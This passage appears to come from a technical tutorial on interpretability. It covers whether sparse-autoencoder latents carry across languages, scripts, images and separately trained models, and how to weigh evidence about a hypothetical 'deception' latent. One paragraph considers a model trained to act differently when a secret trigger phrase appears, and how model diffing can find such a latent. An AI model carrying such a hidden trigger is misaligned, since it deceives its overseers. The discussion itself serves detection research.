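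Karne recorded which latents were active at the last token of each text, in every layer of Gemma 3 27B. Overlap here is the number of latents active on both texts divided by the number active on either, the same measure as in the comparison of TopK designs. These are the averages over all layers:

| Texts compared | What differs | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters | Script | 0.73 |
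| An English sentence and its English paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| Unrelated English and Russian sentences | Everything, including meaning | 0.13 |

With about 15 latents active on each text, an overlap of 0.39 means roughly 8 shared latents, and 0.13 means 3 or 4. Two random sets of 15 from a dictionary of 16,384 would almost never share any. Unrelated sentences are a much better baseline than random sets because they account for whatever most sentences have in common, such as a full stop at the end.

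Matching names and dates, rather than shared meaning, may explain part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.13. News sentences contain names and dates, and digits look the same in English and Russian. The baseline pairs each sentence with an unrelated one that contains different names and dates, so it doesn't remove this effect. Repeating the comparison without sentences that contain names or dates would remove it.

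A smaller experiment with 30 sentences shows why the baseline matters when comparing models. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) tested Gemma 3 models of five sizes, whose tokenizer splits the two Serbian scripts into entirely different tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the same sentence in both scripts had an overlap of 0.50, only slightly more than the baseline of 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21. The overlap for the same sentence rose by only 0.15, but the gap between it and the baseline grew from 0.08 to 0.44.

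All these scores describe whole sets of latents. To test a claim about one latent, the researcher has to count how often that latent is active on each version of the text.

### Moving a concept into another language

Overlap doesn't show that the model uses the shared latents. Clément Dumas and colleagues devised a patching experiment that tests for use, and Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied it to 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a model for mainly European languages. It works as follows:

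1. Ask the model to translate "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to English and Polish to Russian.
2. Store the activations at the last token of the word to be translated, and average them over the language pairs.
3. Ask the model to translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French, and replace the activations at the same position with the average, from a chosen layer onwards.

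The possible answers have different implications:

| Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| "moulin", French for "mill" | The activations carried the concept, and the output language came from elsewhere |
| "jupe", French for "skirt" | The patch did not change the concept |
| "mill" in English or Russian | The activations carried a language along with the concept |

Körner and colleagues selected 256 pairs of nouns with no overlapping words in any of the languages. For most language pairs, the patched model gave the expected word at least as often as when asked to translate that word directly. This was already true early in training, so the shared representation didn't seem to emerge late from separate representations for each language.

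Native speakers then examined the answers and found that some of the apparent improvement came from resolving ambiguous words, not from better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Without a patch, the model might answer "avocado", which counted as an error, while patching in the averaged activations changed the answer to "attorney". Averaging over many languages removes a second meaning that a word has in only one of them. Dumas and colleagues had also found that averaging improves translation, and this effect may partly explain their result. The effect doesn't weaken the claim that a concept can move between languages, and even mildly supports it.

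The experiment covers single nouns, and a patch replaces the whole activation rather than one latent. Two other lines of work come closer to testing individual named latents. Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found latents for grammatical concepts, such as number and tense, that were active across very different languages. Also in 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, largely the same internal components represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, while separate ones determined the language of the answer. When the researchers replaced the components for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in the language of the prompt. Anthropic also reported that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in this model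 as in a smaller one.

### Neutral or English?

Researchers disagree about whether the shared representations in the middle layers are neutral between languages or lean towards English. Some evidence for English comes from decoding the middle layers as if they were the last. Chris Wendler and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 and often found the English word for a concept in earlier layers than the word in the requested language. Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2025) describe the middle layers as a "semantic hub", where inputs with the same meaning have similar activations that can be decoded into the model's dominant language, usually English. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested made key decisions in a representation space closest to English.

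However, this decoding method always returns a word from the vocabulary. An activation that isn't specific to any language might be closest to the English word just because English dominates the training data. Decoding an English word from the middle layers is therefore weaker evidence that the model processes text in English than it seems.

The patching experiment by Körner and colleagues avoids that problem. They compared activations from an English-only copying task with activations averaged over other languages. When the output was English, the English-only patches did best at first. When it was Chinese or Russian, the averages did as well or better. If the middle layers worked in English, the English patches should do better whatever the output language. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because an average over as many as 42 language pairs contains less noise than an activation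 from one pair, which could hide a small English advantage.

A third position is that differences in writing system keep representations separate. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, selected neurons and latents that are active mainly in one language, then rewrote non-Latin text in Latin letters. For Hindi and other languages, the original and rewritten text had mostly different language-specific units, with an overlap typically below 0.3. Overlap with English was close to zero. The larger models could translate the rewritten text reasonably well, so an inability to process it doesn't explain the separation.

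This result and the overlap of 0.73 between the two Serbian scripts can both be right if a model has shared latents for what a sentence is about and separate ones for its written form. The two results are also hard to compare directly, because Verma and colleagues looked only at units chosen for being specific to a language, while Karne counted every active latent. In addition, Hindi that a program has converted to Latin letters is less common in training text than either form of Serbian.

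An experiment by Verma and colleagues supports this. They replaced the activity of selected neurons in Llama 3.2 1B with its average in the other language and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Using English averages for the neurons shared by Hindi and its Latin-letter version raised perplexity on Hindi by only 5%. Doing the same for neurons specific to ordinary Hindi script lowered perplexity to 31% of its original value, but this was not an improvement, because the model had switched to writing English.

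*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar division between layers in Llama 3.2 1B. Latents shared by at least 9 of 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, and those specific to one language were concentrated in the middle to late layers.

The evidence suggests that languages largely share a model's middle layers, with a lean towards English whose size may depend on the training data. Llama 2 was trained overwhelmingly on English text, whereas English made up half of EuroLLM's data for most of its training, so each side may be right about some models and not others.

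### One dictionary for text and images

Vision-language models process pieces of an image, called patches, alongside text tokens, so researchers can train one dictionary on both. They can then separately describe the image patches and the words that activate a latent, and check whether the descriptions match.

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, did this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They compared an ordinary TopK dictionary with a structured one, whose training favours latents that cover a single coherent region of an image. Language models wrote the descriptions and judged whether they agreed. The first column for each design gives the share of labelled latents that had both kinds of description, and the second gives the share of those whose descriptions agreed. Multiplying the two gives the third:

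| Layer | Ordinary: both | Agree | Both and agree | Structured: both | Agree | Both and agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 23% | 72% | 34% | 24% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 25% | 48% | 37% | 18% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 22% | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 20% | 55% | 32% | 18% |

Most latents in the ordinary dictionary were active on both text and images, but fewer than a third of those had matching text and image descriptions. Activity on both is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept. For example, one latent in the structured dictionary responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text. Among latents with both descriptions, the structured design raised the share whose descriptions matched at every layer. At three of the four layers, however, it lowered the share of all latents with matching descriptions, because fewer latents had both.

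The count also depends heavily on how closely the descriptions must match. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, studied 5,000 latents from a dictionary for LLaVA-NeXT, another vision-language model. They called a latent multimodal if two independent models each scored the similarity of its text and image descriptions above 0.8. Of 249 candidates, 132 passed. At a threshold of 0.7, 223 would have passed, and at 0.9 only 23.

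### Passing for the wrong reason

Some words are spelled the same in several languages. In the experiments by Körner and colleagues, the model copied the French word "balustrade" into English, which is acceptable because English borrowed the word. It also copied "coin", which was wrong because the French word means "corner". A latent that is active on "coin" in both languages may be tracking the spelling. Choosing languages with different scripts removes most of these cases, but digits, brand names and punctuation still need checking.

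Translated texts in the training data are harder to exclude. EuroLLM's data includes sentences paired with their translations, so a model could learn that "mill", "molino" and "moulin" belong together without learning much about mills. A latent that responds to these words would be active in all three languages. To test for this, a researcher can describe a mill without naming it, for example as a building where people grind grain. Paraphrases are a weaker check of the same kind. In the smaller Serbian experiment, an original sentence in one script and a paraphrase in the other still had an overlap of 0.47, although such pairs are rare in training data.

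A word's role can also differ from the concept it names. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares programming-language prompts in which a keyword such as "for" starts a loop with prompts in which it merely appears in a comment or a piece of text. Neurons active only in the first case respond to more than the keyword. A similar test for deception would use the earlier near-misses about the word "lie", written in each language.

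When the text examples come from the same pictures as the image examples, as they often do, a latent's text and image descriptions can agree even if it responds to different things in each. Liao and colleagues had a model write a caption for each image and drew their text examples from these captions. Suppose a latent responds to sand in pictures and to the word "surf" in text. Its top examples in both would come from beach scenes, and both descriptions might well be "beach". Lanza and colleagues also showed their labelling model the accompanying question and answer when it described image patches, and the full picture when it described words, so each description could draw on both image and text. They checked that the text descriptions predicted activity on new text, but a description can pass that check and still match the image description partly because the model saw the picture. Two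 safeguards would be to take the text and images from unrelated collections, and to measure how often the image description of one latent agrees with the text description of another.

### Failing for the wrong reason

A latent can also miss a concept in another language although the model represents it there. Karne took latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase and had labels that describe content, such as "political leaders". These are the percentages of cases in which they were silent on another version of the same sentence:

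| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

Karne selected latents that were active in English and Russian, which partly explains the gap between Serbian and the other languages. It doesn't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts, because no Serbian text was used in the selection. At layer 53, a latent was 1.35 times as likely to miss a sentence in Cyrillic as the same sentence in Latin letters, and the latents' labels gave no indication of this difference.

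Poor coverage is the most likely cause. Russian accounts for about 6–7% of web pages, while Serbian accounts for less than 0.3%, and most Serbian pages use the Latin alphabet. The problem may also be in the dictionary rather than the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that dictionaries trained only on English represent patterns specific to other languages weakly or not at all. A latent may also fail to activate because a more general or more specific latent activates on the input instead, as in absorption.

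To tell these causes apart, the researcher can first check whether the model understands the Serbian text, for example by asking questions about it. If it does, she can train a probe on activations from English text and apply it to the Serbian activations. If the probe detects the concept but the latent does not, this suggests a problem with the latent or its dictionary. If the probe also fails, she can train a second probe on Serbian examples to check whether the model encodes the concept differently in Serbian.

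Sometimes a test across languages fails because of the translation. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases in Karne's collection without changes, but only 71% of the Serbian ones. Even a correct translation may not express exactly the same concept. French "femme" means both "wife" and "woman", so a latent for wives should stay inactive on many uses of the word.

### Concepts that should not carry over

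Latents for some concepts should fail the test. A latent for "text in Thai", for example, should be inactive on an English translation. To find such latents, Andrylie and colleagues measured how often each latent was active in each of 15 languages and looked for latents with low entropy across languages, much as the experiments with random models measured entropy across tokens. They also required a latent to be active on at least 98% of the examples in its language, and less than half as often in any other language.

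Only 540 of about two million latents met these conditions. Suppressing the latents for a language made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on other languages. Adding them could move the output towards that language. Counting which ones were active identified the language of a text about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the purpose. A rule that accepted only latents shared across languages would have discarded all 540.

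Hindi in Latin letters activates mostly different units from Hindi in Devanagari, so a latent labelled "Hindi" may represent only Hindi written in Devanagari. Testing it on both scripts would settle which label is right.

The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand what each concept predicts:

| Concept | Translation into another language | Picture of the same content |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge | Active | Active |
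| Text in Thai | Silent | Silent, unless the picture contains Thai writing |
| Words starting with S | Depends on the translated words | Silent |
| Deception | Active | No clear prediction |

Deception has no characteristic look, so a "deception" latent doesn't fail the test if it doesn't activate on a photograph of a swindler. But if it detects 80% of lies in English and 30% in Serbian, and the model can tell the same lies in both languages, the claim that the latent represents deception is false as stated. The researcher can narrow the claim to English, or look for the latents that activate on the Serbian lies and test whether they belong to the same family as the original.

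## Looking for the same concept in independently trained models

Even if a latent detects lies in English, Serbian and Chinese, another training run might have produced a model without it. Researchers also look for the same concept in models that were trained separately, with different starting weights and sometimes different designs, sizes or data. This test changes the network itself, unlike retraining a dictionary with another seed, which changes only the tool used to study it.

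The argument is that separate networks are unlikely to arrive at the same concept by accident. If five of them do, the cause is probably something they share, such as the world their data describe or the task of predicting it. Perrin reasoned the same way about Avogadro's number. But models share many things, and some of them, such as training on the same web pages, make the agreement much less impressive.

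### Two hypotheses about convergence

John Wentworth, an independent researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. According to the hypothesis, only a small summary of a physical system matters to things far away from it, and such summaries are the concepts people typically use. For example, predicting how a gas affects its surroundings usually requires knowing its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of every molecule. The hypothesis also holds that a wide variety of cognitive systems will learn approximately the same summaries. It therefore predicts that networks with very different designs will have internal counterparts of many human concepts.

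A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* objected that an abstraction can be useful without being the only useful one. For example, competing schools in a science may each have concepts that work. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one set of concepts is guaranteed to translate into another. They consider two agents that make identical predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and give conditions under which one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. The guarantee still holds if the conditions are slightly violated. Whether the variables inside real networks meet the conditions is a separate, empirical question. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, distinguish the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical description of it, and criticise the progress of his programme so far.

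Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". Their claim is about whole representations rather than single concepts. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the networks supposedly recover the reality behind them.

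The Platonic representation hypothesis predicts that as models become larger and more capable, they will increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even if one model was trained only on pictures and another only on text. Huh and colleagues suggest this would happen because fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. In their experiments, language models that were better at predicting text tended to match image models more closely. But the match was only 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and they left open whether the gap is due to noise or to real differences between the models.

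They also derive convergence for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one image and one sentence. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together. With enough data and a suitable design, its vectors satisfy

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c$$

where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that the two occur together and $c$ is a constant. If they occur together ten times as often as chance would produce, their dot product is 2.3 above $c$. The ratio is the same for the two images as for the two matching sentences, so an image network and a text network end up with the same table of similarities.

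*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects this explanation. It argues that representations can't converge to a statistical model of reality, because such a model isn't a representation. It also points out that the one-to-one assumption already makes the table identical for every kind of data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption fails in practice. For example, no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

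### Measuring whether two models agree

To compare two independently trained models, researchers give both the same $n$ inputs and compare how each model arranges them. They can't directly compare a direction in one model with a direction in the other, because the axes are unrelated and the two spaces may have different numbers of dimensions.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the pairwise similarities at once. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. Then

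$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T} X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^{\mathsf T} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of dot products, so it equals 1 when the tables are proportional.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues preferred, depends only on which inputs are close to each other in each model. For each input, the researcher lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and calculates the share of neighbours that appear in both lists. If 3 of a bus photograph's ten nearest neighbours are also among the ten nearest to its caption, the score for that pair is 0.3. The final score is the average over all inputs.

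The two measures have very different chance levels. Suppose that two models are completely unrelated, and that each assigns every input $d$ independent random numbers with equal spread. The numerator of CKA is then about $nd^2$ and each factor in the denominator is about $\sqrt{nd(n+d)}$, so

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(n+d)} = \frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 4,096 dimensions and 1,024 inputs, this gives $4096/5120 = 0.8$. The score is high because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles. In both models, each input is therefore similar to itself and hardly similar to any other input, and this shared pattern raises CKA. The expected overlap of neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, or $10/1023 \approx 0.01$ for ten neighbours, whatever the number of dimensions.

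| Dimensions | Inputs | Chance level of CKA | Chance overlap of ten neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 1,024 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

On 1,024 inputs, CKA could rise from 0.33 for two narrow models to 0.80 for two wide ones, even if the models in each pair were unrelated. Actual activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, which lowers the score expected by chance. If the variation were spread evenly over only 100 directions, it would be about 0.09. Corrected versions of CKA also exist.

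Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified this effect of width and a separate effect of depth. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the pairs' chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average for the 12-layer models and about 3.2 for the 32-layer models. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still tend to get a higher best score by chance.

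To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing of inputs, so that a picture of a bus might go with the caption for a cathedral. They apply the same shuffle to all layers, search for the best pair of layers again, and repeat this many times. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffles exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

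A CKA of 0.85 looks impressive, but if $\tau$ is 0.80, the calibrated score is only 0.25.

They repeated the comparison by Huh and colleagues with 204 pairs of language and image models, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. These correlations measure the trend across models, not how many neighbours any two models share.

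Gröger and colleagues conclude that the global convergence largely disappears and that models converge on local neighbourhoods. They call this view the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Some global convergence remains, with a correlation of 0.45. The models they tested matched in which inputs are neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

### How fine the agreement is

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs are the closest 1%, but they may not be very close to the input being compared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) drew neighbours from a larger collection. If the collection has few pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car in both an image model and a language model. If it has millions, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose in the image model and a caption about the same make in the language model.

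For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the proportion of an item's ten nearest neighbours that were the same in both models fell from 13.5% among 1,024 items to 0.8% among 15 million. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million.

Pairs of models that work with the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the enlarged collections, so crowding alone doesn't explain the drop. When Koepke and colleagues used the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, rather than a fixed number, agreement between text and images stayed stable.

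They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. If so, the neighbourhoods that survived calibration would be coarse ones. Some of their other results fit this conclusion less well. They also correlated the models' rankings of pairwise distances on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Agreement between image and language models was 51–58% of the agreement between two image models over all photographs, but 77–85% within single classes, where the distinctions are finer.

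The trend with capability also weakened. For recent language models, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose, although the trend partly held on the benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the contrast between local and global is misleading, because nearest-neighbour scores ignore distances and CKA doesn't. They built a global measure that ignores distances by linking all the inputs, for each model, into a single network with the smallest possible total length, then counting the links that two models share. After calibration, this agreement also generally increased with capability. It weakened when they required the lengths of the links to match. In one setting, a shared link counted only 37% as much as an exact match if its lengths in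 the two models differed by 1%. This measure is still partly local, because at least half the links in such a network join an input to its nearest neighbour.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an explanation in terms of individual concepts. They suppose that each object has a few attributes, and that models represent the same attributes for each object but with different directions and strengths. Objects that share many attributes would then be neighbours in every model, though the distances between them would vary from model to model. As evidence, they found that the sparse lists of latent values from TopK dictionaries often aligned better between image and text models than the original vectors did. Language models also aligned better with text-embedding models on frequent words than on rare ones, as expected if scarce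 data add noise.

Agreement about broad categories is weak evidence for a claim about deception. Two models could both place lies, honest mistakes and stories about swindlers in one region, away from recipes and football, and score well on all these measures. To learn whether both models distinguish a lie from a mistake, a researcher has to test them on that distinction.

### Matching neurons and latents

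Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared single neurons in five separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, using a method that Wes Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2024. They recorded every neuron's activity on five million tokens and matched each neuron to the one in another model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. They then subtracted the neuron's best correlation with a randomly rotated version of the other model's layer, and called the neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best correlation was 0.75, against 0.20 after rotation, would have an excess of 0.55 and count as universal.

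At the last checkpoint examined, about 2,100 of the model's 36,864 neurons (5.7%) passed. The share was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6. More than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later checkpoints. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing the non-universal neurons reportedly changed them very little. The second result is surprising because non-universal neurons make up about 94% of the total, and it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

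Models can have many concepts in common even when only a small share of their neurons are universal, because a concept's direction needn't line up with any neuron. Michael Lan and colleagues therefore trained a dictionary for each model and paired latents whose activity was correlated. Nandan and colleagues describe the result as significant alignment between models. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that such matching pairs only a minority of latents and requires models with the same tokenizer.

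A low match rate between two models is hard to interpret when each model has its own dictionary. Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries for the same model can share only 42% of their latents. If dictionaries for two different models shared 35% under the same matching rule, most of the mismatch could come from the dictionaries. The comparison therefore needs a second dictionary for each model, to measure the match rate within that model.

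Ognev and colleagues avoid matching by training one dictionary for four models with about a billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first cut it into stretches that end at the same place for all four. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as latent 512, is meant to represent the same thing in every model. During training, either all four models jointly determine which latents are active, or one model determines this for all of them. Each model's latent values must also help reconstruct the other models' activations.

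The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for dictionaries trained on one model each. When the 128 active latents were selected separately for each model, all four models shared an average of 59 for a given piece of text. The correlation of latent values between models was 1.8 times as high as for separate dictionaries matched afterwards.

Much of this agreement could come from the training, which directly rewards it. To test this, Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and attach models that had no part in creating it, training only a new encoder and decoder. When they left out each of the four models in turn and attached it later, its reconstruction was about 98% as good as with its own dictionary. This shows that the new model's activations fit the existing dictionary, though the new encoder still learns to select the same entries as the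 original models. Attaching a model with random weights would help show how much of the fit comes from what the new model learned.

Labels were more consistent between models than effects were. Scores for how clearly a label described a latent correlated at about 0.9 between models, although only about a tenth of the labels met the researchers' threshold for clarity. Arad and colleagues' input and output scores correlated at only 0.52 and 0.48. The same latent can therefore be active on similar text in two models but affect their outputs differently.

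### Transformers and state-space models

All the language models above are transformers, in which each position can draw directly on earlier ones. A state-space model such as Mamba instead compresses all earlier input into a fixed-size summary. If both kinds of model learn the same concept, that concept is less likely to depend on the transformer's design.

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder, 2026) compares Mamba-130m with Pythia-70m on ten million tokens of Wikipedia. The paper matches each of 12,288 Mamba latents to the Pythia latent with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. It reports that 99.98% of the Mamba latents are strongly aligned with a Pythia latent.

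The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. The similarities all lie between 0.234 and 0.412, and "aligned" means above 0.35, a threshold the researchers derived from the same data. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 55% of tokens would have a similarity of

$$\frac{0.55^2}{2 \times 0.55 - 0.55^2} \approx 0.38$$

by chance. For latents active on 1% of tokens, the chance level would be about 0.005, and 0.38 would be strong evidence. Everything therefore depends on how often the latents are active, and Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no chance baseline. They also report that Junxuan Wang and colleagues found broad alignment between Mamba and Pythia using correlations.

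Ognev and colleagues partly tested the effect of architecture by attaching Qwen3.5-2B to their frozen dictionary. Three of every four blocks in this model use a linear form of attention that needs less compute. Reconstruction was 97% as good as with the model's own dictionary.

### What the models have in common

Models that agree may have inherited the agreement from a shared source. The comparisons differ in how many such sources they remove:

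| Comparison | What differs | What may still explain agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-2 Small | Mainly the random seed | Training text, design, objective |
| Four language models of similar size | Developer, tokenizer, details of design | Overlapping web text, next-token prediction, the transformer design |
| Mamba and Pythia | How information passes between positions | Training text, objective, tokenizer |
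| A language model and an image model | Kind of data, design, objective | People's choices of what to photograph and describe |

Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement between text and images is to be expected, given overlapping internet data. Bangachev and colleagues cite evidence that similar training objectives increase alignment. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and that designs succeed partly because they suit the available hardware. Similarly, biologists' models of group selection agreed because their makers had chosen similar assumptions.

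A researcher can test a suspected source of a shared concept by varying it. If two models might share a concept because they were trained on the same web pages, she can compare models trained on separate collections of text. Comparing different kinds of data can also help. Huh and colleagues found that arranging colours by how often they occur together in images gives roughly the same layout as arranging colour words by how often they occur together in text, and that this layout resembles human colour perception. Writing habits alone would not explain the result for images.

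Many concepts have no such independent source. Models learn about deception largely from what people have written about it, so they may converge on human descriptions of deceit rather than on deceit itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related worry about the Platonic hypothesis, that convergence may reflect shared statistics, or even spurious correlations, unless something determines what the representations are about. It suggests a criterion based on the tasks a system performs.

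How much this weakens the evidence depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only that models represent deception as people describe it would expect them to converge on human writing. But if she claims that a latent detects a model's own lies, agreement among a hundred models trained on the same detective stories adds little evidence. She needs to test whether the latents still agree on examples in which the models themselves lie, and on similar examples in which they don't.

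### Shared concepts and the model at hand

Even perfect convergence would show only that networks of a certain kind tend to learn a concept, not that a particular model uses it. Effects in the shared dictionary are only moderately correlated between models, so a causal claim about one model may not hold for another. A researcher who has patched a "deception" latent in Llama still has to repeat the experiment in Gemma before claiming that Gemma relies on it.

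The absence of a concept from other models is even weaker evidence. Huh and colleagues expect convergence only among systems that perform well at many tasks, and accept that specialised systems may use their own effective shortcuts. Nagaraj and colleagues found a Mamba latent that was active on the "External links" heading near the end of Wikipedia articles and had no close match in Pythia. They suggest that it helps Mamba reset its compressed memory. If interventions confirmed this, the latent would be real and useful to Mamba even though a transformer may not need it.

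If a developer trained a model to behave differently whenever a secret phrase appears, other models would have no latent for that phrase. Researchers who trusted only shared concepts would discard the concept a safety researcher most needs to find. In model diffing, researchers look for such differences by training one dictionary on both the original model and its fine-tuned version, then examining the latents that mainly one of them uses. Other models can't be expected to contain such a latent, so evidence for it has to come from tests within the model, such as new triggering examples and interventions.

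## Weighing results that share assumptions or disagree

A researcher who has tested a latent in several ways can't reach a verdict just by counting the passes. Some tests share an assumption and would all be wrong if it were false. Others address different claims, so a latent can pass one and fail another without contradiction.

### Counting lines of evidence

Suppose a "deception" latent reappears when the researcher retrains the dictionary with another seed, persists in a larger dictionary and has a counterpart in a dictionary of another architecture. It also agrees with a probe on new examples, and patching it changes the model's answers as predicted. With invented numbers, let genuine latents pass each test 90% of the time and artefacts 20%, and let only 10% of candidates be genuine. Each pass multiplies the odds that the latent is genuine by $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$, so after $n$ independent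 passes the odds are

$$\frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 4.5^n$$

Five passes give odds of about 205 to 1, or a probability of 99.5%.

But the seed, size and architecture tests aren't independent, because they share the same activations, linear decoder and sparsity requirement. Counting them as one test leaves three passes, which give odds of about 10 to 1, or a 91% probability, that the latent isn't an artefact. The chance that it is an artefact rises from about 1 in 200 to 1 in 11.

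Grouping matters even more when a test fails. A failure multiplies the odds by $0.1/0.8$, or one eighth:

| How she counts the tests | All five passed | All passed except the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent tests | 99.5% | 85% |
| Three lines of evidence | 91% | 22% |

Treating the three dictionary tests as one is slightly too strict, since each can catch some artefacts that the others miss. With the shared fault assumed in the earlier calculation, passing all three multiplies the odds by 4.9 instead of 4.5, and the final probability is 92%. The assumed share of genuine candidates has a much larger effect. If it is 1%, three lines of evidence raise the probability to only 48%.

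The researcher can group the tests by listing the faults that would let an artefact pass each one, then putting tests that share a fault together. The groups depend on how she ran the tests. Probing and patching usually belong in separate groups, but if she used the same hundred stories for both, and every liar in them is also a criminal, that overlap could explain why both tests passed. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that methods can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories without being independent in the way a robustness argument requires.

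A researcher can measure how much her tests overlap. Suppose she runs three tests on 1,000 latents from a dictionary trained on a copy of the model with random weights, and 200 latents pass each test. If the tests were independent, about 8 latents would pass all three. If 150 pass all three, the tests together provide little more evidence than one test alone. This check covers only the faults that occur in random models.

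Biologists have met the same problem. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, cites Nicolas Rasmussen's historical study of a structure that appeared under the electron microscope with several methods of preparing the sample. The structure is now considered an artefact, although other scholars have disputed Rasmussen's account.

### Evidence without a common scale

Stegenga's main objection to robustness concerns conflicting evidence, which he thinks is the usual situation in science. He distinguishes inconsistency, where one method supports a hypothesis and another contradicts it, from incongruity, where the results are in different "languages" and can't be compared without further assumptions. Results also differ in intensity. A single striking event may support one conclusion while many unremarkable measurements support the opposite one.

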